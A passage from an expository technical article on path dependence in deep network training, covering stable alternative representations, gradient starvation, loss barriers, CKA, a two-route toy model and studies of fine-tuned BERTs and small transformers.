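# Stable alternative representations and gradient starvation as causes of path dependence in deep networks

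## What path dependence in training means

Training a neural network is path dependent when the finished network depends on the course of training as well as on the data, architecture and objective. Two engineers may train the same architecture on the same images with the same objective and still get different networks, because one shuffled the images differently or used another setting for the first few hundred steps. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms that could make such differences last. A network may settle early into one of several ways of dividing up its task, each of which remains stable under further training. Alternatively, a feature that the network learns early may remove the error signal it would have needed to learn another feature later.

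### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Its units sit in layers. Each unit adds up the outputs of the layer below, multiplied by the weights on the connections, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights. A single number, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples fall short of the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

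$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, using a new batch at each step. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Changing it gives the network different starting weights and a different order of examples. The order matters even when two runs use the same examples, because the gradient of a batch depends on the weights at that step. Training on batch A and then batch B generally leads to different weights than training on B and then A. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), a survey of how a run's history affects its next step, treats this order dependence as a source of memory separate from the running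 averages of past gradients that most training programs also keep. A gradient's influence on those averages fades quickly, halving in about 7 steps with an averaging coefficient of 0.9, 69 steps with 0.99 and 693 steps with 0.999. In a plain run of many thousands of steps, an early event can therefore still matter at the end only through its effect on the weights.

A network learning to tell stop signs from other road signs might be trained on pictures in which every stop sign is a red octagon and every other sign is a blue circle. Colour and shape are both features, properties of the input that a network can detect and use. A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as finding the corners of an octagon. The network's representation of a picture is the pattern of activations (the outputs of its internal units) that encodes it. In this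 example, the network can reach zero training error using colour alone, shape alone or a mixture, and the training loss is the same for all three.

### The 2022 definition

The term "path dependence" entered discussions of AI safety largely through a forum post by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. (An inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well.) They define path dependence as how strongly a network's behaviour depends on the details of its training and on how learning unfolds. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can cause large changes in how the final network generalises, including what it does on inputs unlike those it was trained on. If it is low, one could work out the result without those details, from a fixed preference for some solutions over others, such as a preference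 for small circuits.

The post briefly lists three possible causes of high path dependence. The first is the existence of distinct stable ontologies, meaning different ways of dividing a task into features and circuits, each of which further training leaves unchanged. The second is that early features can "kill gradients", which later literature discusses as gradient starvation. The third is the difficulty of building long serial features, whose parts have to work in sequence and bring no benefit until the whole chain exists. The post also gives three reasons to expect low path dependence: late reorganisations may wipe out early circuits, every route may lead to the same "correct" ontology, and there may be many low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions. Hebbar and Hubinger describe themselves as mostly agnostic about which side is right.

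They also wrote of high and low path-dependence "worlds", which suggests that one answer might hold for all of deep learning. Robert Kirk objected in the comments that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others not, and that one could choose between them. Hubinger agreed. Kirk's framing is better because we can then learn something about small image classifiers from an experiment on one, while leaving the question open for large language models.

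### Three claims under one name

Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence into eight aspects, from variance across runs to the survival of individual circuits. Much of the argument depends on three claims that people easily confuse: that runs with different seeds end up different, that a difference introduced early is still there at the end, and that inspecting the half-trained network lets us predict the final one.

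In the road-sign example, the final networks can differ from seed to seed even if early differences between runs don't affect the outcome. Suppose that every run relies on colour for the first nine tenths of training, and that the order of the last batches then switches about half of the runs to shape. You couldn't predict from a network halfway through training whether its run would switch, and a run pushed towards shape at the start would have drifted back to colour long before the switching began.

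Now suppose that every ordinary run ends up classifying by colour, whatever its seed, but that a burst of unusual training at the start of one run leaves behind a weak shape detector that the network does not yet use. Halfway through training, this run and the ordinary ones all classify by some other feature, such as brightness, so checking which feature each network uses would not distinguish them. Later the shape detector grows, and the altered run ends up classifying by shape. The early difference lasted, even though changing the seed does not affect the outcome and the midpoint check did not reveal the difference.

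In a last variant, every run picks colour in the first tenth of training and keeps it, and the effect of any early push fades before the halfway mark. The half-trained network predicts the final one perfectly, but only because every run has the same outcome. Hebbar and Hubinger therefore ask how well the midpoint predicts properties that vary between runs, where a correct prediction is informative.

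This last variant bears on a question the post leaves open, which is how two kinds of consistency are related. Consistency over time means that the middle of a run predicts its end, and consistency between runs means that one run predicts another. The post notes that a single scale of path dependence assumes that one falls as the other rises. But they can also be high or low together. Both are high when every run picks colour early and keeps it, and both are low when late batches decide the outcome. The post acknowledges that all the properties it lists could vary separately, and groups them on the hypothesis, offered "without proof", that they are correlated. It also suggests a "General factor of path dependence" across tasks and architectures, but doesn't measure one. Each of the three claims therefore needs its own evidence.

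Commenters on the post ran into this problem. One of them trained a small network, two layers of 500 units on toy data, with a penalty on the size of the weights for about 100 steps and then without it. The network learned a different boundary between the classes than it did with no penalty at all, and that boundary persisted for at least 5,000 further steps. He argued that agreement between seeds would not count against path dependence of this kind. Even if all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts led to the same end state, picking out the exception would take only about 50 bits of selection (since $2^{50}$ is roughly $10^{15}$), and a simple early intervention can supply that much. Another commenter accepted the facts but would not call this path dependence, because the path basically does not matter over the runs that the ordinary procedure would produce. The disagreement is over the term,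 but it determines which experiments count as showing path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger list sensitivity to early interventions among their eight aspects, so on their usage a lasting effect of an early intervention is path dependence, even if no choice of seed would have produced the same result.

A proper test of persistence has to isolate it, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe a suitable design. The experimenter trains a network up to some step, copies its entire state (weights, running averages, position in the data), changes one thing in one of the copies, and trains both on the same batches for a short window. Comparing their outputs at the end of the window gives the early effect, and comparing them again at the end of training gives the final effect. If the early effect has disappeared by then, the difference did not persist. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis add that such experiments are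 rare in the literature, where studies usually change several possible carriers of history at once.

### Four levels at which two networks can differ

To call two networks "different", we also have to say how they differ. They can differ in their weights, their representations, their behaviour on the training distribution (inputs of the kind they were trained on), or their behaviour off that distribution. Networks with identical weights are the same in all these respects, but the reverse inferences fail. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, and networks with the same outputs can reach them through different internal features. Networks that agree on the whole training distribution can still disagree on other inputs. For example, the colour network and the shape network both score perfectly on red octagons and blue circles, but give opposite answers to a blue octagon.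 *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that networks with more weights than they need can represent functions that agree on the training data and differ vastly on other inputs.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of comparison methods, divides them mainly into representational measures, which compare internal activations, and functional measures, which compare outputs, and warns that each gives only a partial view. If networks settle into distinct stable ontologies, the difference should appear first in their representations and may or may not affect behaviour. If learning colour has starved the shape feature of gradient, that feature is weak or missing, which can be tested with a picture in which colour and shape disagree. The 2022 definition covers only behaviour,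 so it excludes differences in representation that never change any output, even though the final networks still differ.

It is also harder to prove that two networks are the same than that they differ, because disagreement on one input is enough to prove a difference. As Kirk pointed out, proving that they are the same would require showing that they are basically equivalent on basically all inputs.

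### Why different weights prove little

Take a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Its output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)$$

where $u_i$ holds the weights coming into hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ is the weight going out of it and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Now let units 1 and 2 change places, each taking its incoming and outgoing weights along. The list of weights is different, but the sum contains the same terms in another order, and the function is unchanged for every possible input. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 such orderings, and two layers of 10 have about $1.3\times10^{13}$, since the orderings of each layer combine freely. Deeper networks follow the same rule, as long as whoever reorders one layer rearranges the incoming weights of the next layer to match.

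Random starting weights favor no particular ordering of units, so two runs could learn identical circuits but store them in different places. The distance between their weights would then be large even though the circuits were the same. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also changes the weights without changing the network's function. Entezari and colleagues set this rescaling aside, on the ground that SGD tends towards balanced weights, and treat reordering as the symmetry that matters.

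### The loss barrier

Researchers who want to know whether two solutions belong together often walk in a straight line from the weights of one network to the weights of the other and watch the loss. For networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss barrier is

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big(L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big[\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big]\Big)$$

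The first term is the loss of the blended network, and the bracket is the loss at the same point on a straight line between the two endpoint losses. If the endpoints have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An earlier definition, by Frankle and colleagues, subtracts the average of the two endpoint losses at every point. For these endpoints, it would give a barrier of 0.1 even if the loss rose in a straight line from one to the other. Entezari and colleagues changed the formula so that such a rise counts as no barrier. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers say the two networks are linearly mode connected and lie in the same basin, a connected region of weight space with low loss.

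Ordinary networks trained from different seeds often have large barriers between them. Entezari and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, on handwritten digits. The barrier between the networks was about 0.89, although their test errors were below 1 per cent. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the straight line between two copies of the same trained network that differ only in the order of their units also tends to cross a high barrier. Halfway along that line, each unit is an average of two units with unrelated roles. A high barrier by itself therefore does not show that two networks compute different functions.

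The usual remedy is to search for a reordering of one network's units that brings it close to the other network, then measure the barrier between them. If the barrier vanishes, much of the apparent difference came from how the units were ordered. If it remains, either the networks really differ or the search missed the right ordering, which is plausible given how many orderings there are.

A low barrier is weaker evidence than it seems that two networks are alike. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering their units and found that the barrier nearly disappears when the networks are wide enough. It was 0.013 for a simple network at 16 times its base width, on handwritten digits, and 0.087 for a ResNet-20 at 32 times its base width, on small colour photographs. They measured both barriers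 after rescaling the outputs of the averaged network, whose confidence had dropped. Accuracy stayed high even when they randomly shuffled the units before averaging. Their explanation is that the two sets of weights hardly interfere in very wide networks, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, which averages the answers of the two networks. Two networks with different internal features could therefore have a low barrier. The barrier also depends on the examples used to compute the loss, so a zero barrier on pictures of red octagons and blue circles does not show whether the networks agree on a blue octagon.

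### Centred kernel alignment

For representations the most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. They show the same $n$ examples to both networks and record the activations of a chosen layer in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per example and one column per unit, shifted so that every column averages zero. Units in different networks have no natural pairing, so CKA does not compare columns directly. It asks, within each network, how similar every pair of examples looks (the dot product of their rows), and then compares the two resulting tables of similarities. In its linear form the score is

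$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. A dot product adds up over units in any order, so reordering the units leaves CKA unchanged, and so does rotating the whole space of activations or multiplying all of them by one constant.

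Stretching a representation more in some directions than in others changes its CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues intended this because, as they prove, a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many units as examples. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random initializations, where older measures failed.

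Because of that choice, linear CKA can be low even when two networks hold exactly the same information. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated features of equal size. One network encodes $a$ at ten times the strength of $b$, and another encodes $b$ at ten times the strength of $a$. The next layer could undo the difference by adjusting its weights, yet the networks' CKA is $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives the general result that there are pairs of networks that compute the same function and whose linear CKA tends to zero. A derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that task-irrelevant noise can also lower the score between otherwise identical representations.

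Now suppose both networks encode $a$ at strength ten, but one also encodes $b$ at strength one and the other encodes $c$ at strength one. Their CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or 0.9999, although each has a feature that the other lacks. This is the more troubling error for path dependence, since a weak feature may determine how a network handles an unfamiliar input. Small samples can also inflate CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language-model representations, found that the standard estimate of CKA rose when the data were shuffled to remove any meaningful correspondence, and it used a corrected version for its main results.

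CKA thus measures how closely the large-scale geometry of two representations agrees. It does not identify the cause of a difference, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis caution that representations can differ greatly while accuracy remains similar. To find out whether two networks generalise differently, an experimenter has to test both on inputs where the candidate features disagree, such as a blue octagon or a red circle in the road sign example.

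## The case that training settles into one of several stable representations

On this view, a network trained on the red octagons and blue circles comes to rely on either colour or shape fairly early, and does not switch afterward. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger split the idea into two claims. One is that solutions fall into a small number of discrete clusters instead of lying along a spectrum. They imagine language models that encode "apples are red" either in two neurons in the third layer or in one attention head (a component that moves information between words) in the second layer, and never in any other way.

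The other claim is that the clusters are stable, meaning that a run enters one early and stays there. After a small nudge towards another solution, further training brings the weights back. After a push strong enough to carry the network over a ridge in the loss, further training keeps it on the far side. Interventions should therefore work either completely or hardly at all. If the solutions instead formed a spectrum of equally good ones, a small nudge would leave a small, permanent change, so nudging a trained network and then resuming training can distinguish the two hypotheses.

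Clusters alone do not establish stability, as in the earlier example where the last batches switch half of the runs from colour to shape. Hebbar and Hubinger count an end state as stable even if a much longer run might move from it to the other, as long as training stops before that happens.

### A model with two routes

A very small model shows how gradient descent could produce stable clusters, and also how it could fail to. Suppose that a network's output is the sum of two routes and that the target is 1. Each route is a chain of $L$ weights multiplied together, and all the weights in a route are equal, so the routes contribute $w_1^L$ and $w_2^L$. The residual, which is the error still left, is $r = 1 - w_1^L - w_2^L$, and the loss is $\tfrac12 r^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each weight at the rate

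$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i^{L-1}\, r$$

The residual is the same for both routes. The factor $w_i^{L-1}$ is the product of the other weights in the chain, and it appears because a weight can only affect the output through them.

For $L=2$ the rate is $w_i r$, so both routes grow by the same percentage at every moment and their ratio never changes. If the weights start at 0.2 and 0.15, they end at 0.8 and 0.6, and the routes contribute 0.64 and 0.36. Any other starting ratio gives a different split, so the outcomes depend on the start but don't form clusters.

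For $L=3$ the rate is $w_i^2 r$, and the stronger route grows by a larger percentage than the weaker one. Dividing by $w_i^2$ shows that $1/w_i$ falls at the rate $r$ in both routes, which leaves the difference

$$\frac{1}{w_2}-\frac{1}{w_1}$$

constant throughout training. From the same starts it is about 1.67, and the only way to satisfy that with a residual of zero is for the weights to reach about 0.98 and 0.37. The routes then contribute 0.95 and 0.05. With four weights per chain the split is about 0.998 to 0.002.

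Depth makes the split between the two contributions uneven, but doesn't by itself make that split stable. For $L=3$, every pair of weights whose cubes add up to 1 has zero residual, so training stops at any of them. If we raise $w_2$ from 0.37 to 0.5 at the end of the run and resume training, the contributions settle at about 0.88 and 0.12. The second contribution stays larger than it was before the change, though the first is still dominant.

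Adding weight decay, a common penalty that pulls every weight towards zero at a rate $\lambda w_i$, changes this. For $L=2$ the rate becomes $w_i(r-\lambda)$, which still changes both routes by the same percentage. Their sum settles slightly below 1 and their ratio survives. For $L=3$ the rate becomes $w_i(w_i r-\lambda)$. The stronger route stops growing when $w_1 r=\lambda$, which leaves a residual of $\lambda/w_1$. At that residual the weaker route changes at the rate

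$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}=\lambda w_2\left(\frac{w_2}{w_1}-1\right)$$

This is negative whenever $w_2$ is smaller than $w_1$, so the weaker route shrinks to nothing. An exactly even split can balance, but any small difference between the routes grows. The model now has two stable end states that solve the task, one for each route. (It also has a useless one in which both routes die, if all the weights start below roughly $\lambda$.)

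Now the nudge test gives the result Hebbar and Hubinger describe. With $\lambda=0.01$ and the first route in place, $w_1$ is about 0.997 and $w_2$ is zero. If $w_2$ is raised to 0.5, the second route fades again. Raising it to 1.1 makes the second route permanent and removes the first. The threshold is exactly $w_2=w_1$, because equal weights receive equal updates, so training alone can't change which weight is larger. In the $L=2$ model, by contrast, raising $w_2$ from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the split to about 0.57 and 0.43, where it stays.

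The stronger route stays dominant partly because it has used up most of the residual that the weaker one would need. This is gradient starvation, the subject of the next section, so the two proposed mechanisms are not fully separate. Here, the stronger route takes about five units of time to grow, while the weaker one fades over a time of order $1/\lambda$, or 100 units. If a run stops in between, a weak second route remains, and an observer could easily mistake it for a permanent part of the solution.

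As it stands, the model's two end states are the same network with its units reordered. They differ meaningfully only if the two routes take different features as input. Suppose the first route takes colour and the second takes shape, each coded as +1 for a stop sign and −1 for any other sign. The two codes agree on all the training pictures, so the equations above still hold. They disagree on a blue octagon, for which the output is −0.28 for the $L=2$ network and −0.90 for the $L=3$ network (without weight decay). Both networks classify it as not a stop sign. If only the chosen class is recorded, behaviour looks all-or-nothing at both depths, even though the $L=2$ networks lie on a spectrum. Two clusters of answers are therefore weaker evidence for separate stable representations than two clusters in the representations themselves.

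### Parallel pathways in deep linear networks

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, NeurIPS 2022) analyzes the same effect more fully. It studies networks whose input feeds several separate stacks of layers, called pathways, whose outputs are added together. The networks are linear, meaning that their units apply no nonlinear function, which makes the learning equations tractable. The features are the independent patterns that connect inputs to outputs in the training data. Each pattern has its own strength, and the contributions of all the pathways must add up to that strength. For strong patterns, the paper's equations reduce to the conserved quantity of the toy model, including the difference of reciprocals when each pathway has three layers of weights.

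Shi and colleagues then trained networks with two pathways of 1,000 units per layer on a small task with eight inputs and fifteen outputs. With two layers of weights, the pathways shared every pattern roughly evenly. The split was already uneven at three and four layers, and at seven the strongest patterns were each almost entirely in one pathway. The pathway that held a given pattern changed with the seed. The trend was the same with ReLU units or another common nonlinear function, although the mathematics covers only the linear case. Identical pathways start out exactly equal and share everything evenly in the limit of infinite width, but at any finite width they start out slightly unequal, and depth amplifies the difference.

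With several patterns, two patterns can end up in the same pathway or in different ones, and relabelling the pathways cannot turn one arrangement into the other. This is a modest example of two ways to divide up a task. However, the equations contain no weight decay, and their end states form a continuous line containing every split that adds up to the right strength. Training gathers the networks near the two ends of that line without making the ends stable, as in the $L=3$ model without weight decay. Shi and colleagues do report a kind of stability, illustrated with a simulation, in which small mixtures between different patterns die out, but this does not push a divided pattern into one pathway.

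### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence from language comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is very small by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs where the task is to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

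On new MNLI examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of them agreed on 93.1 per cent of answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a diagnostic set built so that shortcuts fail. One shortcut, which they call lexical overlap, is to infer any second sentence whose words all occur in the first. It works for much of MNLI, but a network using it would also infer "the pilot phoned the nurse" from "the nurse phoned the pilot". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, the networks scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Over all the examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, they scored from 5 to 55 per cent.

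These results show that the seed matters outside the training distribution, even when nearly all the starting weights are identical. They provide little evidence about clusters or stability. McCoy and colleagues tested only finished networks. They suggested that the variation arises because the loss has many equally attractive local minima, but did not check this. The scores on swapped sentences have a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points, which could come from either a continuous spread or a set of clusters. McCoy and colleagues also guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found differences between language models pretrained with different seeds, though again as a range of scores.

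### Clusters separated by loss barriers

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) searched the same 100 networks for the basins that McCoy and colleagues had supposed. They also fine-tuned 100 BERTs to recognise duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 to recognise grammatical sentences (CoLA). For each pair of networks they measured the convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them, and so includes bumps that a comparison of the two endpoints would miss. They sorted the networks into two clusters using only the gaps measured on data like the training data, then compared the clusters on diagnostic sets.

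| Task and number of networks | Test | Mean, larger cluster | Mean, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 100 | ordinary validation set, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, 100 | ordinary validation set, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | PAWS-QQP (reordered words), F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, 48 | ordinary validation set, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
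| | sentences from other linguistics papers, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

(F1 combines the share of duplicates found with the share of reported duplicates that are real. The CoLA score is a correlation between predictions and correct answers.)

The result is clearest on MNLI. The smaller cluster has 12 networks, which behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The larger cluster does better on lexical overlap but has its own shortcut. It accepts as entailed any second sentence that forms a grammatical unit of the first, so from "if the artist slept, the actor ran" it would infer that the artist slept. The bag-of-words networks tend to avoid this error, presumably because they do not track grammatical units. Neither cluster is therefore simply a worse version of the other.

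Differences in the order of units are unlikely to explain the barriers. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and when Juneja and colleagues searched for a better matching of units between runs, they found none better than the original order, though they concede that the search might have missed one.

The evidence from the other two tasks is much weaker. On QQP, the clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic set, and the ordinary validation score separates them better. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the reordered questions may not capture the real difference between the strategies. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single network.

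Even on MNLI, the division is not entirely sharp. Juneja and colleagues note that networks closer to the edge of the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the other cluster, so there is some spectrum within the clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same networks, nonetheless describes sorting them by HANS score and sorting them by basin as essentially equivalent.

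Juneja and colleagues also tested stability by measuring the QQP networks at three stages of fine-tuning. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it during training, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. They conclude that the basins trap training runs and that one might predict a network's final strategy early. These movements are consistent with stable clusters and are much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished networks. The experiment shows that undisturbed runs tend to stay where they are, but it did not test whether training would correct a small perturbation.

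The finding did not extend to RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining. It showed no clear clusters and did better on lexical overlap. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier on top first, with everything else frozen, before fine-tuning the whole network. The alternatives therefore seem to depend on how pretraining and the first steps of fine-tuning leave the weights. Although the straight line between the MNLI clusters crosses a barrier, Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them along which the loss on ordinary data stayed nearly constant. The barrier may still keep gradient descent from moving between clusters, since nothing pushes it along a long flat path, but it separates them less securely than the word "basin" suggests.

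### Seeds that choose between grammar rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, provide the strongest evidence that training can lead to sharply different outcomes. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from scratch on artificial English. One task was to turn statements into questions. A network can do this with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "the dog can run" into "can the dog run?". For "the dog that can't swim can run", the hierarchical rule gives "can the dog that can't swim run?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "can't the dog that swim can run?". The training data included only questions on which the rules agree, and the test used questions on which they differ. A network that follows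 the hierarchical rule therefore scores 100 per cent on the test, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0.

Alongside the questions, the networks had to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied which statements they saw. Some had a clause embedded between the subject and its verb, so the noun nearest the verb was a poor guide to the grammar, while others had added clauses only at the end. When no statement had an embedded clause, networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When every statement had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule, so in both cases the outcome depended largely on the data rather than the seed.

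The seed had more influence when the training data mixed different kinds of examples. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures and measured test accuracy every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. They defined a run's instability as the average change in accuracy between consecutive measurements. Every stable run ended with test accuracy of about 100 or 0 per cent. When 10 per cent of the examples were of the kind that favours the linear rule, some stable runs settled on one rule and some on the other. In the remaining runs, test accuracy oscillated while accuracy on ordinary data stayed perfect.

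Qin and colleagues tracked their runs during training, which gives some evidence about stability, although they, like Juneja and colleagues, did not perturb any network. Their step size shrank steadily, which would by itself make late changes smaller. This cannot fully explain why some runs settled, because others on the same schedule kept oscillating. The oscillating runs are evidence against the strong form of the view, in which every run falls into a cluster early and stays there. On these tasks only some runs did this, and Qin and colleagues report that accuracy is clearly bimodal only after they exclude the unstable runs.

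The variety of the data also affects the outcome. When the copied statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the networks were stable without adopting either rule, because they applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures the runs became unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. As in the toy model, a score of 0 or 100 per cent shows which rule decides the answer, but a network could reach it while keeping a weaker version of the other rule inside.

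Later experiments with small transformers find both clusters and continuous variation. Among the 270 transformers trained in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), those with one layer split into two groups. Most followed a rule based on equal counts of symbols and scored 0 per cent on the unfamiliar test, while a smaller group went by the first symbol and scored about 55 per cent. Three-layer networks behaved in more complicated ways. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), seeds divided between the intended rule and a consistent alternative for two of eight patterns in one experiment, but varied continuously in a second experiment that trained the networks on explicit derivations. Both studies compared final networks and did not test stability, but their results suggest that some tasks produce clusters and others a spectrum, as the two-route model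 would predict.

### Later tests for barriers and stability

Newer studies of fine-tuning often find no substantial barrier. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared two fine-tuning runs of a text model that started from the same weights and used the same examples. The line between the two resulting networks had a barrier of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The networks disagreed with each other on 8.3 per cent of decisions, and the network halfway between them disagreed with each on between 4 and 5 per cent. The function therefore seems to change gradually from one network to the other.

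*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly tested 11 language models trained to answer in French, German or Spanish. For each language, one version learned from translated answers and another learned to imitate the model's behaviour under an instruction. At the worst point on the line between the two versions, the blended model typically kept at least 98 per cent of the gain from training, and never less than 86 per cent. The two kinds of training therefore led to connected solutions. But both versions learned the same explicit behaviour, whereas the clusters in BERT and in the grammar tasks appeared where the training data allowed more than one strategy. The result is therefore stronger evidence against barriers as a general feature of fine-tuning than against those clusters.

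Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) report in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that a network can still rely on a misleading feature after ordinary fine-tuning on new data. They also argue that a barrier on the straight line between two networks implies that the networks use different mechanisms. However, a barrier can also appear when two networks have the same units in a different order, so this needs to be ruled out first. The fine-tuning result is good evidence that a representation can be hard to dislodge, but it does not show that a network returns to that representation after a small perturbation. Small perturbations can have large effects early in training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that changing as little as 0.01 per cent of an image classifier's weights at the start led to a large barrier between the changed and unchanged networks, and that much larger changes were needed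 later on.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the nudge test. It started from a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, trained on a small memory task. The method moved the weights step by step along directions that barely changed the loss, while driving an internal property away from its original value. In one case that property was the representation, as measured by CKA, and in another it was the number of units whose recurrent connections the network did not need. Plain SGD then resumed for 8,000 steps from each new position.

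SGD lowered the loss slightly and moved the weights only a short distance, and in every network each property stayed where the steering had left it. Further training therefore preserves different internal solutions, as the stable-representation view requires. But it preserved whatever solution the experimenters chose and showed no sign of returning to a preferred one, which suggests a continuous range of solutions. The two-route model behaves the same way at either depth when nothing penalises the weaker route. A fairer test for underlying discrete clusters would be to resume training with weight decay for much longer than the penalty takes to remove a weak route.

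## The case that features learned early starve later ones of gradient

Hebbar and Hubinger's second mechanism is gradient starvation, which doesn't require a ridge between solutions. In the road-sign example, once a network has learned colour, it gets every training picture right, so the pictures produce almost no gradient for learning shape. The basic effect follows directly from the usual loss function for classification, but researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour of real networks it explains.

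### The shrinking residual

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a stop sign and $-1$ for any other sign, and let a positive output $f(x)$ mean "stop sign". The margin is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$ on one example. Gradient descent moves each weight $w$ in proportion to

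$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}$$

The gradient for each weight is the product of the residual, which is the same for every weight in the network, and the amount by which a change in that weight would raise the margin. The residual is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If one feature has already produced a margin of 6, the network therefore learns the next feature from a signal about 200 times weaker than at the start.

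Suppose a network's output is $f = 3a\cdot\text{colour} + b\cdot\text{shape}$, where each feature is $+1$ for a stop sign and $-1$ otherwise. The factor of 3 makes colour the stronger input, perhaps because it fills more of the picture. If both weights start at zero, $a$ grows three times as fast as $b$, so colour contributes nine times as much to the margin as shape does. When the margin reaches 6, colour supplies 5.4 of it and shape 0.6. A network trained on shape alone would have reached a margin of about 3.6 in the same time. The shape input is equally strong in both networks, so the difference between 0.6 and 3.6 comes entirely from the residual. On a blue octagon, the network trained on both features outputs $-5.4+0.6=-4.8$, which gives a probability below 1 per cent that the sign is a stop sign.

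Each example has its own residual. If the training data included a few blue octagons, the colour network would misclassify them with residuals of about 0.99, so they would keep pushing it towards shape at nearly full strength. Starvation is therefore most severe when the early feature predicts the label of every example. A few exceptions may not prevent it, however, because a large network can memorise them instead of learning shape.

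Starvation also depends on the loss. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, has a residual of 1 up to a margin of 1 and zero after that, so it reduces the signal later than the logistic loss does, but removes it completely. The logistic residual never reaches zero, so a starved feature may still be learned late, or may never be learned.

### The origin of the term

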